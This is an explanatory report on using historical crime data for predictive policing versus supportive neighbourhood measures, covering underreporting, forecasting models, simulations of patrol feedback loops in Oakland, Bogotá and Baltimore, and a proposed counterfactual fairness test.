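# Using Historical Crime Data for Policing or for Neighbourhood Support: Fairness and Effectiveness

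## Crime records, crime forecasts and what can be done with them

Police departments record each crime that someone reports to them or that an officer comes across. Maps of several years of these records show crime returning to the same few streets, and city governments use this pattern to decide where to act. The National Institute of Justice, in *From Crime Mapping to Crime Forecasting* (2019), dates the first crime maps to 1829, when Adriano Balbi and André Michel Guerry charted crime and schooling in France. The newest form of using crime maps and records this way is predictive policing, which uses statistical forecasts based on past records to choose places or people for police attention. William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began promoting the idea with federal officials in 2008.

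A city can respond to a crime forecast in different ways. If it expects robberies on certain blocks next month, it can send patrols there, search pedestrians or install cameras. It can also put up street lights, clear abandoned lots or pay people to settle disputes before they turn violent. Whether the result is fair and effective depends partly on the crime records used and partly on which response the city chooses.

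### How a crime enters police files

Recorded crime is crime that enters police files, which is never all crime. According to Tapp and Coen (2025) in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, police learn of a crime from the victim, from a third party such as a witness or a school official, or because officers are already at the scene. Many victims do not report crimes because they fear reprisal, do not want to get the offender into trouble, expect the police to do nothing, or think the matter private or trivial.

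Surveys help estimate how much crime is missing from police records. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics interviews a large national sample of households about crimes they have experienced, whether or not the police know about them. In *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023*, Wang and Thompson (2025) pooled four years of these interviews. Among urban residents, the police learned of 73% of motor vehicle thefts, 63% of robberies, 42% of burglaries and trespasses, and 20% of other thefts. They learned of 38% of all violent crimes in the survey against urban residents and 51% of those against rural residents.

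These percentages are rough. The standard error on the urban robbery figure is nearly five percentage points even with four years of data pooled, and single-year figures fluctuate. Tapp and Coen put the national figure for robbery at 42% in 2023 and 73% in 2024, when the bureau gave its old questionnaire to only half the usual sample. The wording of the questions also affects the estimates. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives 2024 estimates of 10.6 million "other thefts" from the old questionnaire and 13.9 million from the redesigned one.

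A map of reported urban burglaries includes roughly four in ten of those that occur. It can still rank neighbourhoods correctly if residents of each report burglaries at about the same rate. The map will understate burglary where people distrust the police or expect nothing from them.

Drug offences usually enter police records because an officer went looking for them, since neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to complain. The Office for National Statistics leaves drug possession out of the equivalent survey in England and Wales because the offence has no specific victim, so the survey cannot provide its usual check on the police count. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) states that police activity such as stop and search can raise or lower the number of recorded drug offences.

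In the year to March 2026, police in England and Wales closed 50.3% of robberies and 70.6% of non-residential burglaries without identifying a suspect, compared with 10.3% of drug offences. When police find drugs in a search, they usually also find the person carrying them, so they record the offence and the suspect together. Recording rules widen the gap somewhat, because officers have to record an offence without a direct victim only if they already have the evidence to prove it, a higher standard than the one for a victim's report.

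If residents of two districts use drugs at the same rate but officers search twice as many people in one of them, that district will show about twice as many possession offences, provided the searches are equally well aimed. Doubling the patrols would not double recorded robberies, because most robbery records start with a call from the victim. The difference is one of degree, since officers interrupt some robberies and neighbours report some drug dealing. It still explains why critics worry most about forecasts built on drug arrests. Police sent to a place record more crime there, and the new records lead to more police being sent, a cycle known as a feedback loop.

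"Crime data" can mean several things, including calls for service, arrests and all reported crimes. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, said at a workshop covered in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) that forecasts built on each of these can differ, because different people and decisions produce each kind of data.

### How strongly crime concentrates

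In *Crime Hot Spots*, Weisburd and Zastrow (2021) counted crime reports on 83,547 street segments in New York, each covering both sides of a street from one intersection to the next. In 2020, 1.38% of the segments had a quarter of the reported crime and 5.71% had half. Almost half of the segments had none. Criminologists call a small area with far more recorded crime than most a hot spot. Nearly all the New York segments that were hot spots in 2010 were hot spots again in 2020.

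The same maps are a reason not to write off whole neighbourhoods. Some of the worst segments adjoin segments with little or no crime, and even in the hardest-hit parts of the Bronx most streets are fairly quiet. The segment with the most recorded crime in the city is beside Macy's department store, and the obvious explanation is the volume of shoppers and merchandise.

Percentages like these exaggerate how concentrated crime is. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020), in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, give the example of 300 homicides in a year spread over the roughly 120,000 street segments that they count in New York. Even if there were no clustering at all and every homicide happened on a different segment, 0.25% of segments would account for all of them. They therefore compared the real distribution of crimes in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia with a simulation that scattered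 the same number of crimes at random. Most types of crime did cluster, but less than the raw percentages suggest, and they clustered least in the neighbourhoods with the most crime. A city that focuses on a few blocks would therefore reach a smaller share of the problem in the districts that need help most.

### Two ways to make a forecast

The simpler method is kernel density mapping, which smooths past crimes into a continuous surface of risk. An analyst places a small mound over the location of each past crime, highest at the centre and sloping away to nothing, and then adds up the heights wherever mounds overlap:

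risk at a point = Σ K(dᵢ / h)

Here dᵢ is the distance from the point to crime i, h is the width of the mound, and K is its shape. Suppose each mound has a height of 1 at the centre and falls in a straight line to 0 at 200 metres. A street corner 50 metres from one burglary and 100 metres from another scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. A corner 150 metres from a single burglary scores 0.25. The analyst has to choose the width. Wide mounds blur the differences between neighbouring streets, while narrow ones only reproduce the individual crimes of last year.

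The basic map ignores time, so a burglary from last night counts the same as one from eleven months ago. The self-exciting model takes time into account. It comes from seismology, where researchers use it to forecast aftershocks. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes how the commercial system PredPol adopted it for crime. The reasoning is that one burglary raises the risk of another nearby for a while, either because the same group comes back or because whatever made the first house an easy target has not changed. Ferguson described a tool of this type that used incident reports and calls for service but no arrest data, and marked 500-by-500-foot cells on a map for officers to patrol.

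For each cell, the expected number of crimes per day at time t is

rate = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μ, is the cell's background rate, which is constant over time. The sum runs over past crimes in the cell, and tᵢ is the time of crime i. Each crime adds a boost that starts at θω and fades at a rate set by ω. The boost from a single crime adds up to θ over all later days, so θ is the number of further crimes that each crime directly triggers in the model.

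In this example, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. One cell has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, about seven a year, and had burglaries two days ago and ten days ago. The more recent burglary adds 0.03 × exp(−0.2), or about 0.025, and the older one adds 0.03 × exp(−1), or about 0.011. Together with the background rate, this gives a forecast of roughly 0.056 a day. A second cell has twice the background rate, 0.04, but no recent burglaries, so its forecast stays at 0.04. Today the first cell ranks higher and gets the patrol. If neither cell has another burglary, the first cell's boost shrinks and the second cell ranks higher again after about six days.

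Even with the boost, the first cell has only about a 5% chance of a burglary today. An officer sent there will nearly always find no burglary in progress, and will have to decide what to do with the time.

Some evidence supports the aftershock idea. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, told the National Academies workshop that in Philadelphia the likelihood of another shooting within 400 feet was 33% higher than expected in the two weeks after a shooting. However, evaluations funded by the National Institute of Justice found that police departments were likely to overestimate the number of repeat burglaries. An initial analysis of the institute's forecasting competition in Portland, Oregon, found that even a naive forecast could compete with sophisticated models when crimes were plentiful. When crimes were rare, the sophisticated models also failed. An ordinary map of past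 crime therefore already provides much of what a forecast offers.

Both methods are place-based, meaning they forecast where crime will occur. Risk terrain modeling also does this, using features that past crimes cluster around, such as vacant buildings or bars. Person-based methods estimate who will commit a crime or be the victim of one.

### The forecast and the response

Ratcliffe divided predictive policing into the prediction and the police response, and thought the response more essential. The division is useful beyond policing because the same ranked list of cells can go to a patrol commander or to the department that repairs street lamps. Punitive use means responding to a forecast with measures that burden people, such as enforcement patrols, stops, searches and surveillance, while supportive use means responding with resources or help, such as lighting, repairs, mediation, services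 or jobs.

The line between policing and support is blurred. An officer on foot may question teenagers or help a resident who has been locked out, and both would look the same on the duty roster. A floodlight aimed at a housing block can make the walk home safer and still feel like surveillance to someone trying to sleep there. Ferguson grouped lighting and cameras together as changes to the environment that early forecasting programmes used to deter crime. Whether a measure counts as policing or support depends on how the people who live with it experience it, which can differ from one household to the next.

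A response meant to help residents does not necessarily work either. In the burglary evaluations mentioned above, residents near a recent break-in received a warning that their homes might be burgled next. The warnings led to little or no reduction in repeat burglaries, although residents liked getting them.

At the workshop, Ferguson reported worries that police departments could use forecasting data to justify over-policing and additional stops in disadvantaged areas, and that cities could shift money from supporting communities to watching them. Ratcliffe replied, in effect, that critics should compare forecasts with existing practice. Sergeants have always sent extra officers to places they thought were dangerous, with their own biases and no written method for anyone to inspect. He added that more than half of the people shot in Philadelphia were within two blocks of home and over 90%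 were not white, so a police force that stays away from hot spots fails people it has often failed before.

This is a persuasive argument for using forecasts instead of a sergeant's hunches, but it does not show that a patrol is the best thing to send. Showing that would require comparing patrols with lights, repairs or mediation in similar places, counting both the crime prevented and the burden on residents.

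### Measuring an effect on crime

A fall in crime after a city acts is weak evidence that the action worked. Crime may have been falling everywhere. Cities also tend to act in places where crime has just been high, and an unusually bad month is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one even if the city does nothing. Researchers therefore need a comparison group of similar places that did not get the measure.

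The most reliable way to form a comparison group is a randomized trial, which assigns places or people to the measure by chance. With enough of them, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute later differences to the measure. Without random assignment, researchers often use difference-in-differences. For example, if robberies fall from 200 to 150 on blocks with new lights and from 200 to 180 on blocks without, the estimated effect is a reduction of 30, not 50, because robberies would probably have fallen by 20 anyway. The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the lights, which no one can observe directly.

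Crime may also move to nearby places or other times instead of stopping. To detect this displacement, evaluators also count crimes in the surrounding streets, where they sometimes find that crime has fallen rather than risen. Youngsub Lee of University College London presented a review of 161 studies to the National Academies workshop. The review's top category included only studies that randomized, tested the forecasts in the field and accounted for displacement. Studies that only ran an algorithm on old data ranked lower. They can show that a forecast was accurate, but not that acting on it prevented any crime.

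Even good trials can involve too few crimes to tell an effect from chance. In one Philadelphia experiment, a 31% drop in property crime amounted, by Ratcliffe's account, to three fewer crimes over three months in three patrolled areas. That implies a starting count of about ten, and a count that averages ten commonly varies by three in either direction by chance.

Most evaluations also rely on recorded crime, and the intervention being studied can change how much crime gets recorded. Extra officers may discourage drug dealing but also make more drug arrests, so recorded drug crime rises while dealing falls. Residents who begin to trust the police may report burglaries they would not have reported before. Homicide figures are much less affected, but a few blocks seldom have enough homicides in a year to measure a change.

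## How patrols change the records: simulations of Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore

Nobody has a full count of the crimes that police miss in a real city, so it is hard to measure how far the feedback loop between patrols and crime records distorts forecasts. Researchers therefore use simulations, in which they set or estimate the true amount of crime in each area, simulate patrols, and compare the resulting records with that amount.

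### Drug arrests in Oakland

The best-known simulation uses drug offences in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, chose drugs because people report their own drug use in a national health survey, so drug use can be estimated without police data. They built a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents with the same demographic make-up as the city, and used the survey to estimate how many people in each small grid square used illegal drugs.

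By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the populated parts of Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard. These two areas, where most residents are non-white and on low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the police drug records through the self-exciting model that PredPol had published and counted how often it would have flagged each square for extra patrols in 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The model only passed on an imbalance already in the records, so this result involves no feedback.

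In a separate run, they increased the number of crimes observed each day in the flagged squares by 20%, to represent what extra officers might find, and fed the additional crimes into later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for flagged and unflagged squares grew larger than in the run without the extra crimes. Because the 20% was an assumption, the run shows the direction of the feedback effect but not its actual size.

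PredPol objected that its forecasts use neither drug offences nor arrests. In *Human in the Loop* (2018), Isaac replied that the study used drug crime because an outside benchmark existed for it. He also cited emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crime. The emails show that PredPol was willing to sell such forecasts, but they don't show that any city used them to direct patrols. The benchmark is also imperfect, because the survey counts drug users, while police arrest dealers as well, who may be concentrated in fewer places. However, only extreme clustering could explain a 200-fold difference.

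New York is a real example of enforcement changing drug records. Isaac describes research on arrests for possessing marijuana in public, which rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. The police had shifted their attention from transit and tourist areas to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens, and the housing police went from no such arrests to 3,769. Changes in the number of people smoking marijuana could hardly explain such a large increase.

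### How a small difference can grow

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer, two regions and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in region A and black balls for recorded crimes in region B. The model repeats these steps every day:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the region of that colour.
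2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

Crimes in the region without the officer never enter the urn.

If the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either region, the fair result is an even split of patrols, but the urn does not tend towards one. It settles at a proportion that depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. Two identical regions could end up with 90% and 10% of the patrols, and this would seem justified because the officer would also find 90% of the recorded crimes in the first region.

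Now suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. Patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52% of the visits. In the model, B eventually gets all of them, because a visit to B adds slightly more balls on average than a visit to A, and the extra balls lead to more visits.

A's share of the visits can fall very slowly. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and follows its average path, A still gets a third of the visits after nearly 8,000 years of daily patrols. The loop runs faster when the difference in crime is larger or when the model discards old records, which makes each new record count for more. Ensign and colleagues tested both conditions with the Oakland data, removing each ball with a probability of 1% a day. In proportion to estimated drug use, the busier of two neighbourhoods should have received 56.7% of the patrols,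 but in runs of 1,000 days it ended up with practically all of them.

Reports from residents weaken the effect because they come from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer goes. When Ensign and colleagues gave reports and police discoveries equal weight, the urn model still produced the wrong split, but the error was much smaller. Their formula gives the busier neighbourhood about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. They also ran year-long simulations of PredPol's model. Its patrol shares varied wildly from run to run, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback when they included many resident reports.

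Their correction discards some of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often officers visit each area. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the department drops 90% of the discoveries from A and 10% of those from B. If the two areas have equal crime and officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, nine remain from each. All resident reports stay in the data, because patrols did not produce them. With this change, the urn model converged on the correct split, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around it.

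A department could apply the correction without changing its forecasting software, but it would have to know which records came from officers and where the officers had been. The method also assumes that residents of both regions report the same proportion of crimes, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail otherwise.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Leaving arrests and police discoveries out of the data would stop patrols from adding what they find, but it would not make the forecasts accurate, as Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) showed in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They took their figures from a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, in the first half of 2014. Across the city's 19 urban districts, between 5% and 18% of residents had been victims of crime, and between 13% and 33% of victims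 had reported it.

The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match each district's population and victimization rate, then deleted the share that victims in that district would not have reported. They trained one self-exciting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. For each of 189 days, they used each model to select the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts. They repeated the whole process 50 times.

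The model trained on all crimes gave each district about the right number of hot spots, but the model trained only on reported crimes gave some districts too few and others too many. Usaquén had the highest victimization rate in the city and the lowest reporting rate, 13%, and received only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, received 126.1%. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where the reporting rate was 15%, a square needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the errors did not come from the choice of a self-exciting model.

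Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate, to correct for unreported crimes, brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares within the district. Every square in a district is adjusted by the same factor, so the correction cannot show which squares had the most unreported crimes. Finding that out would require a separate survey for each square, and such surveys usually record where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

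The errors did not divide simply between rich and poor districts. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, but Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a low reporting rate of 17%. The pattern is clearer among individuals. *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026) cites a later national survey in which Bogotá residents of the two highest socioeconomic classes were twice as likely to report a crime as those of the two lowest. District averages can hide that difference, because rich and poor neighbourhoods often share a district and the mix of crimes varies between districts.

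González and colleagues also tested whether experienced officers correct for unequal reporting. They showed Colombian police captains the number of reports and the reporting rate in two fictitious neighbourhoods and paid them for guessing correctly which had more crime. For example, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75% imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at a rate of 50% imply 200, so the neighbourhood with fewer reports has more crime. When the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, the captains chose correctly 77% of the time. When they had to adjust for the reporting rate to find the right answer, they chose correctly only 41% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

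In another version of the task, patrolling an area raised its reporting rate in the next round. An earlier draft of the study, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), reports that when the area with more reporting also had a head start, 37% of the 182 captains fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of overestimating crime there. Many who ignored the reporting rate also overrode an algorithm that corrected for it. A feedback loop can therefore arise without forecasting software, and better software may not break it if commanders trust the raw counts more.

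### Forecasts and hot spot maps in Baltimore

In a simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues compared forecasts with existing practice, as Ratcliffe urged critics to do. They tested PredPol's model against two kernel density maps, one based on the past month of records and one on at least a year of records. They used each method to distribute officers daily for 300 days from 1 January 2019.

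The researchers tested eight settings by varying three conditions. They simulated either 40 or 400 officers, used data on either all recorded crimes or only aggravated assaults, and assumed that residents reported either no crimes or 40% of them, a figure based on national survey rates. They ran each setting 20 times, using each day's detected and reported crimes to allocate patrols the next day.

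Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol's patrols detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. PredPol also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average share of patrols in five settings, and in patrols relative to crime in six. But it got worse faster on most measures. Its patrols became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with three for the map with the longer history. By the last day, that map was the most accurate method in six settings. A city that tested PredPol for a few months might therefore see its advantages without noticing that its performance was getting worse.

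The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its patrols shifted toward Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crime records, they shifted toward White neighbourhoods in most settings, and places such as Canton and Mount Vernon received a larger share of patrols than of crime. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. Results from Oakland drug arrests do not apply to every city or type of crime.

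All these comparisons treat Baltimore's police records as the complete list of crimes. A method counts as fair if it sends patrols in proportion to recorded crime, even if earlier patrols or unequal reporting have already skewed the records. The simulation also applies the same 40% reporting rate everywhere, so it leaves out the effect of unequal reporting that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá.

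### What keeps a loop going

The Baltimore simulation assumes that each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there. With k officers, the chance that at least one detects it is

1 − (1 − 0.5)ᵏ

Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 crimes each, but the first has three officers and the second has one. The three officers detect 87.5 crimes on average and the single officer detects 50. The first neighbourhood has half the crime, three quarters of the officers and 64% of the detected crimes.

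If residents independently report 40% of all crimes, they add 5 of the 12.5 that the three officers missed and 20 of the 50 that the single officer missed. The records now contain 92.5 crimes from the first neighbourhood and 70 from the second, so the first neighbourhood's share falls to 57%. If the department assigns its four officers in proportion to these records, the first neighbourhood gets about 2.3 officers instead of three. Repeating the process brings the two neighbourhoods' shares closer together. The feedback loop gradually weakens in this case because a third officer mostly sees crimes that the other two have already detected.

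If detections rose in proportion to the number of officers, 75% of detections would occur in the first neighbourhood. Without reports from residents, it would keep 75% of the officers indefinitely.

The loop is much stronger when the department sends every officer to the neighbourhood with the highest forecast. With all four officers in the first neighbourhood, patrols and residents' reports would together put about 96 of its 100 crimes on record. In the second neighbourhood, which would have no officers, the records would include only the 40 crimes that residents report. It would need more than 240 crimes to get the highest forecast.

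A 50% chance of detection is also very high for most crimes. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that police hear of, and officers at the scene report about 6%. If each officer in the example had a 2% chance of detecting a crime and residents still reported 40%, the first neighbourhood would have only 51% of the records. For drug possession, which residents seldom report, it would still have close to 75%, which supports the critics who worry most about drug arrests.

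However, resident reports are not completely independent of policing. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household larcenies. This would slightly strengthen the feedback loop.

Patrols that prevent crime have the opposite effect, because recorded crime falls in the areas they cover and the next forecast sends officers elsewhere. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of loop balancing because it stabilizes a system, whereas a reinforcing loop pushes a system further in one direction. Akpinar and colleagues point out that a balancing loop can also cause problems if a department withdraws patrols from a place because they were preventing crime there.

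Crime patterns also change for reasons unrelated to patrols, such as the weather. In the Baltimore simulation, bias sometimes fell while new reports were drawing officers from one group of neighbourhoods to another. Semsar and colleagues expect the bias to grow again once the officers settle in the new neighbourhoods, but the simulation was too short to confirm this.

### Street lights and missing reports

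If a city uses crime records to choose where to put street lights, the lights will contribute far less to the feedback loop than patrols do, because officers on patrol make arrests and write reports. The lights may still affect the records, for instance if witnesses see more and call the police more often.

Unequal reporting is as much of a problem for placing street lights as for sending patrols. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 crimes each, and residents report 60% of them in one and 30% in the other. Even if the police do nothing wrong, a city that places 90 lights in proportion to recorded crime will give 60 to the first neighbourhood and 30 to the second, although both need them equally.

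Crime reports can misdirect the lights even when the lights reduce crime. Suppose the city puts its whole first batch of lights in the neighbourhood with more reports, and crime there falls by a third, from 100 crimes to about 67, of which residents report 40. The other neighbourhood still has 100 crimes but only 30 reports, so the next batch would also go to the first neighbourhood, even though it is now the safer of the two.

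The error harms different people depending on how the city responds. When a city sends enforcement patrols, residents who report a lot of crime may face more stops than the true level of crime justifies. Those who report little avoid the stops but also lose whatever protection the patrols offer. When a city installs lights, residents who report little lose the benefit, and nothing offsets that loss. They may be the people with the most reason to avoid the police. Isaac cites research estimating that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers beat a man named Frank Jude. If the city had allocated lights by calls for help, those neighbourhoods would have had lower priority.

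A city has more time to correct errors in its crime records when it plans lighting than when it plans patrols. A patrol forecast may change every day, but a street light stays in place for years, so officials can survey residents or walk the streets at night before installing it. The Bogotá results suggest that even district-level reporting rates would help officials divide a lighting budget between districts, although they would need other information to choose the streets.

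*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that checks whether an area's pattern of crime reports resembles those of comparable areas. An unusual pattern can indicate where a survey would be most useful, but it does not measure how much crime is missing from the records, since the area may really differ from the others.

### From simulated patrols to real ones

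None of the four simulations used forecasts that a police department had followed. The Markup (2021), a news organization that investigated PredPol, made this point about the Oakland study and added that independent reviews are rare because forecasting companies have not released their raw data. Real officers may ignore a forecast, spend ten minutes in a flagged area and leave, or search more aggressively because they expect to find crime. Each of these would change the strength of the feedback loop, as would any crime the patrols prevented, which all four simulations leave out.

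The simulations also count patrols or recorded crimes, not the people whom officers stop, search or arrest. A field trial in Los Angeles collected arrest data, so it is better evidence about arrests than any simulation.

She and colleagues argue that a simulation can be useful without making exact predictions, because it can identify which choices matter most. By that standard, these four studies suggest what a city could check before it acts on a forecast: how many of its records come from officers, whether it sends patrols only to the highest-ranked places, and how much reporting varies between neighbourhoods. To find out how strong the feedback loop is in practice, a department would also have to log where its officers went and mark each crime record as a resident's report or an officer's discovery. Researchers could then estimate how many more crimes a second or third officer detects,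 instead of assuming a figure such as 50%.

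## A proposed test of fairness: would the data still predict crime in a just society?

A police department could correct every error in its records and still use them unfairly. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes two ways injustice affects data. Unjust practices can make the data wrong, as when arrest figures overstate crime in a heavily policed area. They can also create real differences that accurate data record, such as the low pay of people whom employers have discriminated against. Better record-keeping would fix only the first problem. If decades of housing segregation have left a neighbourhood with more robberies, an accurate crime map will show this, and a department that follows the map will send more patrols there.

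Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose a test that applies even when the data are accurate. They ask whether past crime would still predict future crime in a just society. If not, they think a city should hesitate to use the data to send police, but has an extra reason to use them to send help.

### A forecast and a set of cameras

Their argument starts with two imaginary systems. In one, police use past records to forecast crime and send extra patrols to the areas where they expect the most. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, software scans footage from nearby cameras for suspects and directs officers to the scene or nearby streets.

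Both systems bring police to the same neighbourhoods, because violent crime is concentrated there. Loi and colleagues cite an estimate that violent crime rates in Black neighbourhoods in the United States are on average five times those in White neighbourhoods. Innocent residents of Black neighbourhoods face more mistaken stops, searches and shootings under either system. The three philosophers nevertheless think the camera system seems less unfair, and they want to know why. Their claim is only about fairness, and they accept that cameras may be worse for privacy or may lack residents' consent.

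They reject two simple explanations. The first is that the camera system sends officers only after a crime has happened, while a forecast can send them to a street where nothing happens. But police also send officers in advance to protests, large events and busy stations, and this seems reasonable. The second is that forecasts treat people as predictable and so fail to respect their capacity to choose, but a place-based forecast makes no prediction about any particular resident.

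Loi and colleagues attribute the difference between camera footage and historical crime data to structural injustice, meaning lasting disadvantage caused by unjust policies and practices such as housing segregation. Camera footage would help identify a robber in any society, but they think past crime predicts future crime in many neighbourhoods only because injustice has concentrated crime there.

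### The principle and its four steps

They call their proposal the Counterfactual Independence Principle. Evidence passes the principle's test if it would still help to predict or establish an outcome in a "nearby possible world", an imagined society much like the real one but without the relevant injustice. Under the principle, people should be more cautious about using evidence punitively if it fails the test than if it passes.

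The test has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without the unjust mechanism and ask whether the evidence would still be relevant.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. If not, it fails.

Loi and colleagues' main example of evidence that fails the test is chronic violence in a segregated neighbourhood. They trace this violence to redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in areas, many of them Black, that lenders and officials had marked as risky. Redlining led to segregation, then to disinvestment, underfunded schools, few jobs, concentrated poverty and finally more crime. They expect that without redlining and segregation, crime would be more evenly spread and its past locations would be a poor guide to its future ones.

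Theft at a busy station, by contrast, happens because crowds gather, people are distracted, and a pickpocket can disappear. None of this depends on an unjust policy. Records of past thefts would still be useful in a just society, so they pass the test. The New York hot spot beside Macy's would probably pass for the same reason.

A run of burglaries on one block over several nights also passes the test. Police can expect another burglary soon because of how burglars behave, and burglars would presumably behave that way in a just society too. The block may be in the same segregated neighbourhood as the chronic violence. The test depends on why the evidence is predictive, so some evidence from a neighbourhood can pass while other evidence from it fails.

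The self-exciting model that PredPol used combines both kinds of evidence. In the earlier example, nearly two thirds of the forecast for the cell with two recent burglaries came from the temporary boost, the kind of pattern that passes the test. The other cell's forecast came entirely from the background rate, which passes or fails depending on why burglary is common there. Loi and colleagues list PredPol among the problematic systems because it relies on long-standing clusters of crime. By their own reasoning, though, the two parts of the formula should be judged separately, and a department could report them separately to its officers.

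### Why failing the test favours help

The argument is unusual in that the same test result counts against one response and in favour of another. Loi and colleagues introduce this idea with a medical example. Suppose patients on low incomes benefit less from a scarce drug because they have trouble getting to follow-up appointments or storing the medicine. Income would not predict the drug's success if everyone had equal access to care, so this evidence fails the test. A hospital could use the prediction to give the drug to someone else, which would make poor patients worse off. It could instead offer them transport and help with housing, so that the drug works as well for them as for anyone.

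A city has a similar choice when its records show chronic violence in a segregated neighbourhood. It can respond with patrols, more stop-and-frisk or surveillance. It can also install better street lighting, support a neighbourhood watch or pay for mediators to help people settle disputes. Because injustice helped make the data predictive, the city has a reason to be cautious about the punitive measures and an additional reason to provide the supportive ones.

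When evidence passes the test, the principle does not restrict its use for either kind of response, although other moral limits still apply. For example, a high blood alcohol reading would mean the same thing in a just society, so officials can use it to suspend a driver's licence or to offer counselling.

Suppose two blocks have the same number of robberies, one because it is beside a station and the other because of decades of disinvestment. If the city can afford to light only one block, robbery counts give it no reason to prefer either, but the principle favours the block that suffered disinvestment. If the city has only one enforcement patrol, the principle favours the block beside the station. Residents of the disinvested block might welcome the lights but still resent the patrol going elsewhere.

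### Rival accounts of the unfairness

A common statistical standard requires forecasts to have equal error rates for different groups. One type of error is a false alarm, when police flag a block and no crime follows. Suppose half of all high-risk blocks and a tenth of all low-risk blocks will have a robbery next month. District A has 60 high-risk blocks and 40 low-risk ones, while District B has 20 and 80. Police flag every high-risk block. Of the 66 blocks in District A that have no robbery, police flagged 30, or 45%. In District B, they flagged 10 of 82, or 12%.

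The forecast is equally accurate about each type of block, but innocent people in District A are much more likely to live on a block that police flagged for no reason. Eidelson (2021) argues in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that any algorithm designed to be right as often as possible will produce such gaps when one group has worse outcomes. Police could close the gap by flagging fewer blocks in District A, but they would then ignore blocks there that are as dangerous as the ones they patrol in District B.

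Loi and colleagues think forecasts would seem less fair than cameras even if both produced false alarms at the same rate. A department could equalize the rates by demanding stronger evidence before acting on a forecast. The argument depends on an intuition, though, and someone who no longer saw a difference in fairness once the rates were equal could reasonably conclude that error rates had been the problem.

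Hellman offers a second account. In one of her examples, a life insurer charges Amy, a victim of domestic abuse, more because abuse victims are more likely to die. The price may be accurate, but the insurer bases it on a wrong done to Amy and worsens its harm. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. A decision can also compound injustice by relying on the direct effects of a wrong, as when an employer rejects an applicant who lacks skills because her school was unjustly underfunded. On this view, a police department that responds to the effects of segregation with more searches further harms the people who suffered from segregation.

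Loi and colleagues object that the camera system also compounds injustice. Segregation helped cause the crimes on the footage, and officers will mistakenly stop some innocent people nearby. But Hellman holds that stronger reasons can outweigh the reason against compounding injustice. A robbery that has just happened is a much stronger reason to send officers than a 5% chance of a burglary today. Her account can explain why cameras seem more acceptable, even if both systems compound injustice.

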